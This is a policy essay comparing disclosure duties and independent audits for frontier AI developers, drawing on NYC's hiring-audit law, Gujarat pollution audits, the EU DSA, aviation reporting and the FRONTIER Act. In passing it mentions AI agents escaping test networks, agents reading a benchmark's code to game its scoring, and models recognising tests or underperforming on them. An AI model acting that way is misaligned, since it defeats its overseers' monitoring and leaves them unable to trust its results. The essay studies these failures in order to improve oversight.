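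Reporting an incident costs an AI developer money through lawyers' fees, staff time, bad publicity and possible lawsuits, even though the report itself carries no fine. Suppose these costs total $300,000. California's maximum penalty for not reporting is $1 million, so on financial grounds alone, the company gains from reporting only if it expects more than a 30% chance that the state would find out it hadn't. At a 10% chance, the expected penalty is $100,000, so the company would expect to save $200,000 by not reporting.

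Audits raise the chance that others will discover a failure a company kept quiet. Employees do too, because they can report a developer's silence about a critical safety incident, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes. The resulting damage to the company's reputation may be much greater than the fine. The law sets no penalty for failures it does not cover, so for those the company has only its reputation and conscience to consider.

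Kaplow and Shavell also show that the authority must keep examining people even if everyone who breaks the rule reports it, because people report only while silence is risky. In their model, the authority saves money by not examining anyone who has reported. This saving does not carry over well to AI, where a report should often start an investigation into the cause.

### When it pays not to look

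Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know what they have done. A company that has to investigate to find out may decide it is better off not knowing.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, describe how the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its Colorado brewery at considerable expense and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal emissions of ethanol. The state then used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions otherwise.

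In one model, an investigation leaves documents that help the regulator, so a company that finds a problem and does not fix it faces a larger expected fine than a company that never looked. In one numerical example, the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering a violation if the company has investigated and a 15% chance if it has not. With a $1 million fine, the expected fines are $300,000 and $150,000. For an AI developer, the equivalent document is a flagged transcript that somebody has read.

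A duty to disclose can discourage firms from looking for problems. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish good news and withhold bad news. Its silence makes customers suspicious, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding something or never looked. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm must publish bad news too, so the research is worth less to it and fewer firms do any. If this effect is strong enough, the duty is self-defeating because firms have little to disclose.

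Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on how much less firms investigate when disclosure is mandatory and how much the public gains from what they reveal.

Their model is about customers deciding what to buy, but AI developers have other reasons to look for failures. For example, OpenAI's agents knocked out a file service that the company itself used. Developers are probably less tempted to ignore failures that damage their own systems than those that harm strangers, such as the owners of a little-known wiki.

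Suppose, in the invented example, that the law expands to cover every detected failure and the developer responds by looking less, detecting only 40 failures instead of 60. It reports 32 of them, which is still more than the 24 under the narrow law. The broader law would stop revealing more failures only if detection fell by half, to 30. But a developer that detects half as many failures can also repair only half as many, so a law could increase the number of reports and still leave people less safe.

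### When publication costs the auditor access

Rules that force an auditor to publish can weaken audits. Most audits of frontier developers still depend on the developer's invitation, and a company that expects every finding to appear in the press may narrow the scope, withhold records or invite nobody. Employees may also be less frank with the auditor.

In the example, the audit finds 40.8 additional failures if the auditor can read the incident log, and 22.8 otherwise. If mandatory publication led the company to withhold the log, the public would get a full account of fewer failures. If the auditor kept everything secret in return for the log, the company's board might learn of all 40.8 while the public learned of none. Neither arrangement is satisfactory, and which is worse depends on whether the board acts on what it learns.

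The auditor may also soften the findings to keep the company's goodwill, a pressure that METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face report. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, because the auditor would no longer need the company to invite it back.

### Making it safer to look and to tell

Mandatory disclosure can discourage companies from looking for problems, and the most direct remedy is to require them to look. Polinsky and Shavell observe that disclosure rules would no longer have this drawback if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information. In practice, regulators know too little to do this well. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

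A law could similarly require developers to monitor all their internal agents and keep the logs. A developer could comply with a monitor that almost never raises an alarm, and a regulator couldn't tell from the paperwork. An auditor could find out by planting known failures and counting how many the monitor catches. METR did something close to this at Anthropic. Audits can therefore make a monitoring duty enforceable, and that duty stops developers from avoiding disclosure by not looking for failures.

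Penalties can also favour companies that investigate themselves, as in Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposal to set higher fines for those that do not. Suppose a violation does $1 million of harm, and the chance of discovery is 30% if the company investigated and 15% if it did not. Fines of about $3.3 million and $6.7 million respectively would make the expected fine $1 million in both cases, so the company would no longer gain by staying ignorant.

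A regulator usually cannot tell which companies have investigated themselves, so one proposal is to use indirect signs. The fine could be lower when the company's own records led the regulator to the violation and higher when the regulator found it some other way. An AI regulator, for example, might treat a failure it finds in the developer's log more leniently than one it hears about from a victim.

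They also propose an extra fine for harm from problems that the company would have fixed if it had known about them. This reverses the usual approach, which punishes a company more severely if it knew about a problem and ignored it. The rule would cover failures like the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, because the company wanted the network sealed and could presumably have closed the connection easily.

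Protecting companies that report promptly would make reporting less risky for them. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a paper based on India's telecoms sector, recommends combining mandatory reports of high-risk incidents with liability protection for reports made in good faith. Companies that report would also get access to anonymised lessons from the whole industry. The protection should probably be limited, because Guerrero and Innes found that limited immunity for US companies that reported their own environmental violations tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

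Companies can report tactically even under well-designed protection. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company may disclose its smaller violations hoping that the regulator will not look for the large ones. An authority that audits only the companies that report nothing would miss those large violations.

Confidentiality can also make reporting less risky for companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, says that companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. There is evidence of this in cyber insurance, and AI companies have the same reason to do it. The paper recommends mandatory disclosure, clearer liability rules, and anonymised voluntary reporting to a government database.

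Some readers can receive more detail than others, or receive it sooner. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general lessons widely and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators how a company's internal models relate to its public ones, and telling the public after a short delay.

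Hochberg proposes that developers' failure reports state whether an independent monitor has confirmed the fix. The reports would also state how long the developer took to detect the failure and trace its source, what it changed, and whether the change removed the cause or only penalised the behaviour. They would leave out details that could help a model evade the monitors. This is a realistic concern, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident read their benchmark's paper and code to learn how it scored them. Hochberg found no existing body with both the access and the mandate to receive such reports from all developers.

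The people affected by a failure also need to hear about it. Hochberg points to a computer security practice that handles this fairly well. Whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies privately, and usually publishes it only after a fix is available.

### The case for starting with disclosure

Some people think governments should require disclosure now and leave compulsory audits until later. California took this course with SB 53, the final version of which left out compulsory audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) describes the bill as putting parts of the state's expert report on frontier AI into law.

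The best argument for this order is that competent audits are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. There were also no technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, so different assessors' results were hard to compare. If a law required audits from every large developer at once, some of the work would probably go to firms that did not know what to look for.

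Disclosure doesn't depend on an auditing profession, since a company can publish its safety framework this year and anyone can read it. Bommasani and colleagues note that thousands of people outside the companies are willing to evaluate AI risks, many more than developers and their contractors employ. These people also have a wider range of backgrounds and no commercial ties to the developer. They would still need access to the models and permission to test them, but published claims give them something to check, as the Midas Project's comparison of OpenAI's documents showed. Incident reports can also help auditors write better standards by showing which failures happen in practice.

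Cost is a weaker argument, at least for large companies. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year. The company may find it harder to spare its own experts' time. The Frontier Model Forum adds that repeating a full set of tests takes substantial time and computing power, and that companies may be unable to share some of the necessary infrastructure securely.

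Audits had become more practical by late 2026. METR had completed two embedded assessments, and several other evaluators were preparing their own. The shortage of qualified people is still a good reason to introduce compulsory audits gradually, but not to delay the first ones, since auditors gain experience by doing audits.

### The case for verification

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers. Many details that matter for safety are confidential for good reasons. Publishing how a safeguard works, for instance, could help people get around it. Even if a company published everything, most readers would lack the expertise to interpret it. A company that assesses its own safety also has an interest in a good result, because a bad one could delay a release. Readers of a published test result often cannot tell what conditions produced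 it or whether the company left out worse results.

They expect the problem to grow. Companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally, publish less to avoid helping criminals, and build models whose behaviour is harder to explain. Models may also become better at deception or deliberately do badly on tests, which would make published scores misleading even if the company is honest.

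Competition makes unverified claims even less reliable. A careless developer can describe its monitoring in the same words as a careful one without paying for good monitoring. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the careful company is at a disadvantage. Auditors who work with several developers can compare them and check one company for faults they have already seen at another.

The paper has many authors who work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The Frontier Model Forum represents the companies that would be audited. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, but the argument about unnoticed failures does not depend on anyone's motives. In the invented example, even an honest developer could not report the 40 failures it had missed.

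The argument is weaker against a disclosure law that also requires monitoring, because the developer would then find more failures itself. California's law does not require monitoring. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that the law relies on employees to warn of a specific new risk from a released model before harm occurs.

### False assurance

An audit can also do harm if people trust it too much. In financial auditing, the "expectations gap" is the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor has checked. Brundage and colleagues give an example of what a level 1 auditor might conclude after three weeks: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A hurried reader could easily take this to mean that the system is safe.

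A little arithmetic shows how much comfort a clean result should give. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious hidden failure, and that an audit would find such a failure 30% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the failure exists is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system has a particular failure. If an audit would find that failure 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the risk only to about 15%. If the audit would find it 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the risk to about 5%. If the auditor has the same blind spot as the developer, the risk stays at 20%. When a company relaxes its monitoring after a clean report, or a customer gives the company's agents wider permissions, the added danger can easily outweigh a drop from 20% to 15%.

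A clean audit result also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues write that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse, or drop to a lower level, when one of them changes. For this to work, the company has to promptly tell the auditor about changes or let the auditor monitor them, so a reliable audit depends on continuing disclosure. Nobody has yet settled how large a change should trigger a new examination.

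The danger is greatest if a clean audit protects a company from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues see it as an advantage that an audit can serve as legal evidence of reasonable care, and this might well persuade reluctant companies to accept one. But if any certificate provides full protection, a company has a strong incentive to buy the least demanding audit that qualifies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification. A court could instead treat the audit as one piece of evidence and ask what the auditor examined, which would make a thorough audit worth more to the company than a superficial one.

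## What happened where audits or reporting were already required

New York City's audit requirement for automated hiring tools, in force since July 2023, is the closest precedent for compulsory AI audits. The EU has required yearly audits of large online platforms for nearly as long. Older audit and reporting schemes for polluting factories, pilots and hospitals provide better evidence about what makes auditors and employees tell the truth, though they did not involve AI.

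### Employers that publish nothing

New York's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

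A few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The audit requirement covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives the score.

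An employer may have published nothing because it doesn't use such a tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply to it, is still looking for an auditor, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they contacted employers to check their findings, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent to applicants later. The main problem, however, is that nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit, and a larger sample would not solve it.

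Laws on frontier AI mostly avoid this problem in defining which companies are covered, but not in deciding which incidents count, because developers classify incidents themselves. If a state's annual summary lists no critical safety incidents, readers won't know whether there were none or whether developers classified them as something else. A law could reduce this uncertainty by requiring developers to report how many events they considered and rejected, and why. For hiring tools, Wright and colleagues propose removing most of employers' discretion by covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it.

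### What the published audits revealed

The early audits looked reassuring, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected falling below 0.8. However, auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

A company's lawyers might well recommend this. A low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, while the city's maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The researchers could not find out why, and their data do not prove that employers generally hide bad results.

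*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough for the audit to be counted. Publication therefore exposed some possible discrimination, even though employers had a reason to withhold the worst results.

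The figures were often unreliable because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 applicants had not stated their sex, and all were women. If the tool rejected them all, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to about 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. If all of those applicants belonged to one group, which they consider unlikely, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would be 28%.

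Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit can satisfy a requirement to publish a ratio but can't detect bias in the tool.

The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. A tool may be fair on average across 20 companies and still discriminate at one that sets an unusually high cut-off score. Similarly, a frontier model could pass an audit under typical settings and still fail when a customer uses different ones.

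Part of the trouble is that the city never specified what an auditor must be able to see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. The law places its duties on employers, who often lack the evidence an auditor would need.

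### A city that waited for complaints

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

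The department's staff had not followed their own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. A second check found weaknesses that the first had missed, even though both used public documents. But the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that had published none.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts audits under this law, note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect hotline would have missed many violations, because rejected applicants seldom know that software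 made the decision.

The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It agreed to consult technical experts and to check that employers renew their audits every year. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

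Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more staff, a larger budget and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The poor results up to 2025 are therefore evidence only about an audit law with weak enforcement.

The law still changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had avoided the tools altogether, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used them but not for jobs in New York. Avoiding the tools reduces bias from them, but applicants may not be better off, because human recruiters can also discriminate and nobody has to audit them.

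Connecticut has since borrowed from New York's approach but does not require an audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that from October 2027, employers there must tell people about AI tools used in employment decisions, and courts hearing discrimination claims may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias. Careful testing may therefore help an employer even though the law doesn't require it.

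### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there with high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

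Under the usual system, many audit reports were false. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently did not take all the measurements. The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same plants. For airborne particles, 7% of plants were above the legal limit according to the auditors' reports, compared with 59% according to the engineers' measurements. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

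The sample contained 473 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the new system. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- Independent engineers rechecked 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more, up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

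False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors did not become completely honest, as the share of particle readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) suggests:

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore came from the firms' incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This matters for AI, where people often treat an auditor's independence as mainly a question of character.

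Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They doubt that some would work alone. For example, if a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will keep getting work, even if someone occasionally rechecks the readings. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which is weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Rechecks may also have helped by themselves, since auditors at plants under the usual system reported more accurately when the engineers had recently rechecked their work.

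More honest reports also led to cleaner factories. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when readings from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group count for less. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution.

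The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the cuts in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports gave a plant a strong reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them. An AI audit law with small or unlikely penalties could similarly produce truthful reports that developers do little about.

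The new system did nothing to bring in plants that avoided audits. Depending on the year and group, 26% to 36% of plants filed no report, some on the grounds that the rules did not apply to them. Better incentives for auditors do not solve New York's coverage problem.

The experiment supports having someone other than the developer choose and pay AI auditors, but copying it would be difficult. In the first year, Gujarat had 42 audit firms that could do much the same work, while few organisations can assess a frontier model. AI auditors also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where this learning is expensive, but those would also give auditors more time to become friendly with the company.

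AI audits are also harder to recheck. The engineers typically returned within about ten days and measured the same chemicals with the same methods. A second auditor of an AI model might find that the model had changed, or that it behaved differently because it detected a test. Work on stored records would be easier to recheck. For example, a second team could read a random sample of the transcripts that the first team had cleared.

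### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act largely avoids New York's coverage problem. The European Commission decides which online platforms and search engines count as very large, based on a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company cannot exempt itself. Every year, each of these companies must assess the risks its service creates, pay for an independent audit, and publish the results with confidential details removed. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to explain how it will make them or justify not making them.

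*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the audits check compliance with the Act's own requirements. Many of the first reports, published in late 2024, identified duties that a platform had not fully met. But some duties are much easier to audit than others. An auditor can readily check whether users can appeal when a platform removes a post. It is much harder to establish that a platform has found all the serious risks in its recommendation algorithm, and an audit could miss a risk that the company had also missed.

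The platforms still choose and pay their auditors. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, limits how long an auditor can keep the same client, and bars firms that have recently done related consulting work for the platform. These rules remove some obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor may still want to be rehired the next year. The Act also does not require anyone to recheck a random sample of the auditor's work, which engineers did in Gujarat.

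Researchers have a right to data that does not depend on the auditor. Platforms must give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request non-public data to study risks in the EU. This helps with blind spots because neither the platform nor its auditor chooses the research question. Researchers still have to know enough about the platform to request the right data.

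Enforcement of this right has been slow. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023. In July 2024 it preliminarily found that X was obstructing researchers, among other breaches. It fined the company €120 million in December 2025 for blocking researchers' access, running an inadequate archive of advertisements and misleading users with its verification badges. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too difficult.

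The Commission issued its preliminary view on X several months before the first audit reports were published, so it did not need those reports to find the problem. The case took two years from opening to fine. A right of access that takes two years to enforce would not help much in investigating an AI agent that is breaking into other people's computers now. For urgent failures, auditors would need access that a company had set up in advance, or a regulator that could order access within days.

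### Why pilots report near misses

US aviation has a reporting system that people use even when nothing has gone badly wrong. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

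The aviation regulator set up a national system for reporting such events in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the system in 1976. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details from the reports, then share the lessons in a public database and in safety alerts.

If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within 10 days, the regulator will normally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another recent violation. The system has received more than two million reports.

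These reports cannot show how often near misses happen, because nobody knows how many people don't report them. The system's history also cannot show how much of the effect came from confidentiality and how much from protection against penalties. But it suggests that many people will disclose their own mistakes when they trust the recipient and reporting makes punishment less likely.

The protection covers individuals, whereas the state laws on frontier AI require companies to report. An engineer who left a test network open has little personal reason to tell a regulator. A confidential system for AI could take reports directly from engineers and send anonymised warnings to other developers. Keeping an engineer's name secret would be harder than in aviation, because there are few frontier developers and a detailed description of an incident might identify the company and the team.

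### Why hospital staff do not report errors

A reporting system can miss most failures even when staff are supposed to use it, as happened in US hospitals. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department checked hospitals' internal reporting systems for cases where medical care had caused harm, which doctors had identified from the records of a sample of Medicare patients. The systems had captured only about 14% of those cases.

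Hospital administrators mostly attributed under-reporting to causes other than fear of blame, which is the usual explanation. They said staff had not recognised about 62% of all the harmful events as something they should report. Another 25% or so were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. Administrators may have been reluctant to admit that their staff were afraid, so these figures could understate the effect of fear.

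Confidentiality and protection from punishment would do little for the 62%, because a nurse who thinks a complication is normal sees nothing to report. OpenAI's on-call staff were in a similar position before the Hugging Face break-in. In such cases, a list of specific events that staff must always report would probably help more than a larger fine. So would having outsiders read a random sample of records whether or not anyone has reported a problem, which is how the hospitals' gap was found.

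## Laws and proposals that combine disclosure with audits

Illinois has the only US state law that will require frontier developers both to disclose information about their models and to have outside audits. EU rules combine the two more loosely, and bills before the US Congress would go further than either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank survey of such rules, reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. People agree much less about who should check that the frameworks work and what should happen if they don't.

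### Illinois's yearly audit

From January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Cooley, the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assesses its internal controls, identifies material deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor must have suitable expertise, avoid certain conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of it, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

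A company can comply fully and still have a failing model. Suppose it commits in its framework to run a set of tests before staff use a new model internally. It runs the tests, and the model passes because it recognises them as tests. An auditor checking compliance would correctly confirm that the company kept its commitment, but would miss the failure.

The review of internal controls is more promising. An auditor who asked how OpenAI handled security alarms in June 2026 could have learned that on-call staff had let a hacking test continue after an alarm. Illinois also requires the framework to cover the risk that models used internally get around oversight, which gives the auditor a reason to ask how alarms are handled.

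An auditor who read a sample of records would rarely find the failure itself. If an auditor had read a random 1,000 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July 2026, and each of the three break-ins took up one run, the chance of seeing at least one break-in would have been about 2%. Testing the network's isolation directly would have worked far better, but a compliance audit includes that test only if the framework includes a promise to seal the network or the auditor treats isolation as an internal control.

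Yearly audits also leave long gaps between independent checks. A connection that opens the week after the auditor leaves can stay open for most of a year before the next one.

Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It suggests that they review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. The public would want audit reports to lead regulators to unresolved risks, but if a company follows Cooley's advice too eagerly, its auditor could have less information to review.

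### Why California and New York have no audit duty

California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in late amendments as a concession to opponents, although nobody had shown that the audits would fail. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly audits.

New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, and neither law requires audits. The wish for similar rules in both states probably influenced the amendment more than any judgement about audits.

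Both states still require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. A developer that let an outsider run one small test could apparently comply by describing that test.

### Outside evaluators and official inspections in the EU

Under the EU's code of practice, developers should have qualified independent evaluators test new models for systemic risk. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The developer chooses the evaluators and need only give them "appropriate" access. Any reports they write go to the AI Office with the developer's own report on the model.

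Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026.

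These powers let the Commission audit without an invitation, but it still needs a reason to use them. It would have had no reason to inspect Anthropic's test network in the spring of 2026, when even Anthropic did not know that anything was wrong. Another weakness is that the Act may not cover models that escape during testing, which is when the year's worst known failures happened.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

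The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to combine disclosure and audits in one law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill went to committee on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system. The duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years:

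| | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework |
| Very large developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The yearly audit resembles Illinois's. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on site and may restrict note-taking.

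The continuing assessment is harder, because the verifier must judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. It covers models that the company uses only internally. The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company therefore could not soften a draft before the government read it, as it might under OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with outside assessors. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. If an official thought the company had redacted too much, the Under Secretary would read the original and decide.

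After each report, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. If the verifier concludes that new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident, to check a repair or to reproduce a verifier's findings. This resembles the unannounced rechecks in Gujarat, where auditors became more honest when somebody might repeat their measurements, except that the developer would know about the extra assessment.

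Verifiers would have a strong reason to find failures. They could lose their licence if a model they had assessed turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless they had already reported the weakness and the developer had ignored their advice. But verifiers might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

The bill would also shield licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This would make it easier to recruit verifiers, but it would leave punishing careless ones almost entirely to the Under Secretary.

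It is also unclear how a verifier would decide which safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can test whether a monitor catches an escaping agent, but two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether faster drug research outweighs a small chance of mass death.

The original bill requires broader incident reporting than any state does. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and so does any theft of a model's weights. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to support a reasonable belief that it occurred. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and help enforce penalties of up to $1 million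 per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days. Later orders could last 90 days at a time, and the Secretary could renew them. Companies that disobeyed would risk fines of $10 million a day.

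Verification under the bill would not start quickly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 30 June 2027. Even if a verifier with spare capacity got a licence that day, the largest developers would have until 30 June 2028 to hire one.

The bill's treatment of state law drew the most serious objection. The bill would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting obligations on developers, and would probably have overridden Illinois's audit before it began. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft the best federal proposal so far but harmful on balance, because it overrode so much state law. Reactions to the July version were warmer. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works, praised its narrower limits on states and its "strong auditing provisions"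 (Capitol Releases).

### The three bills in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

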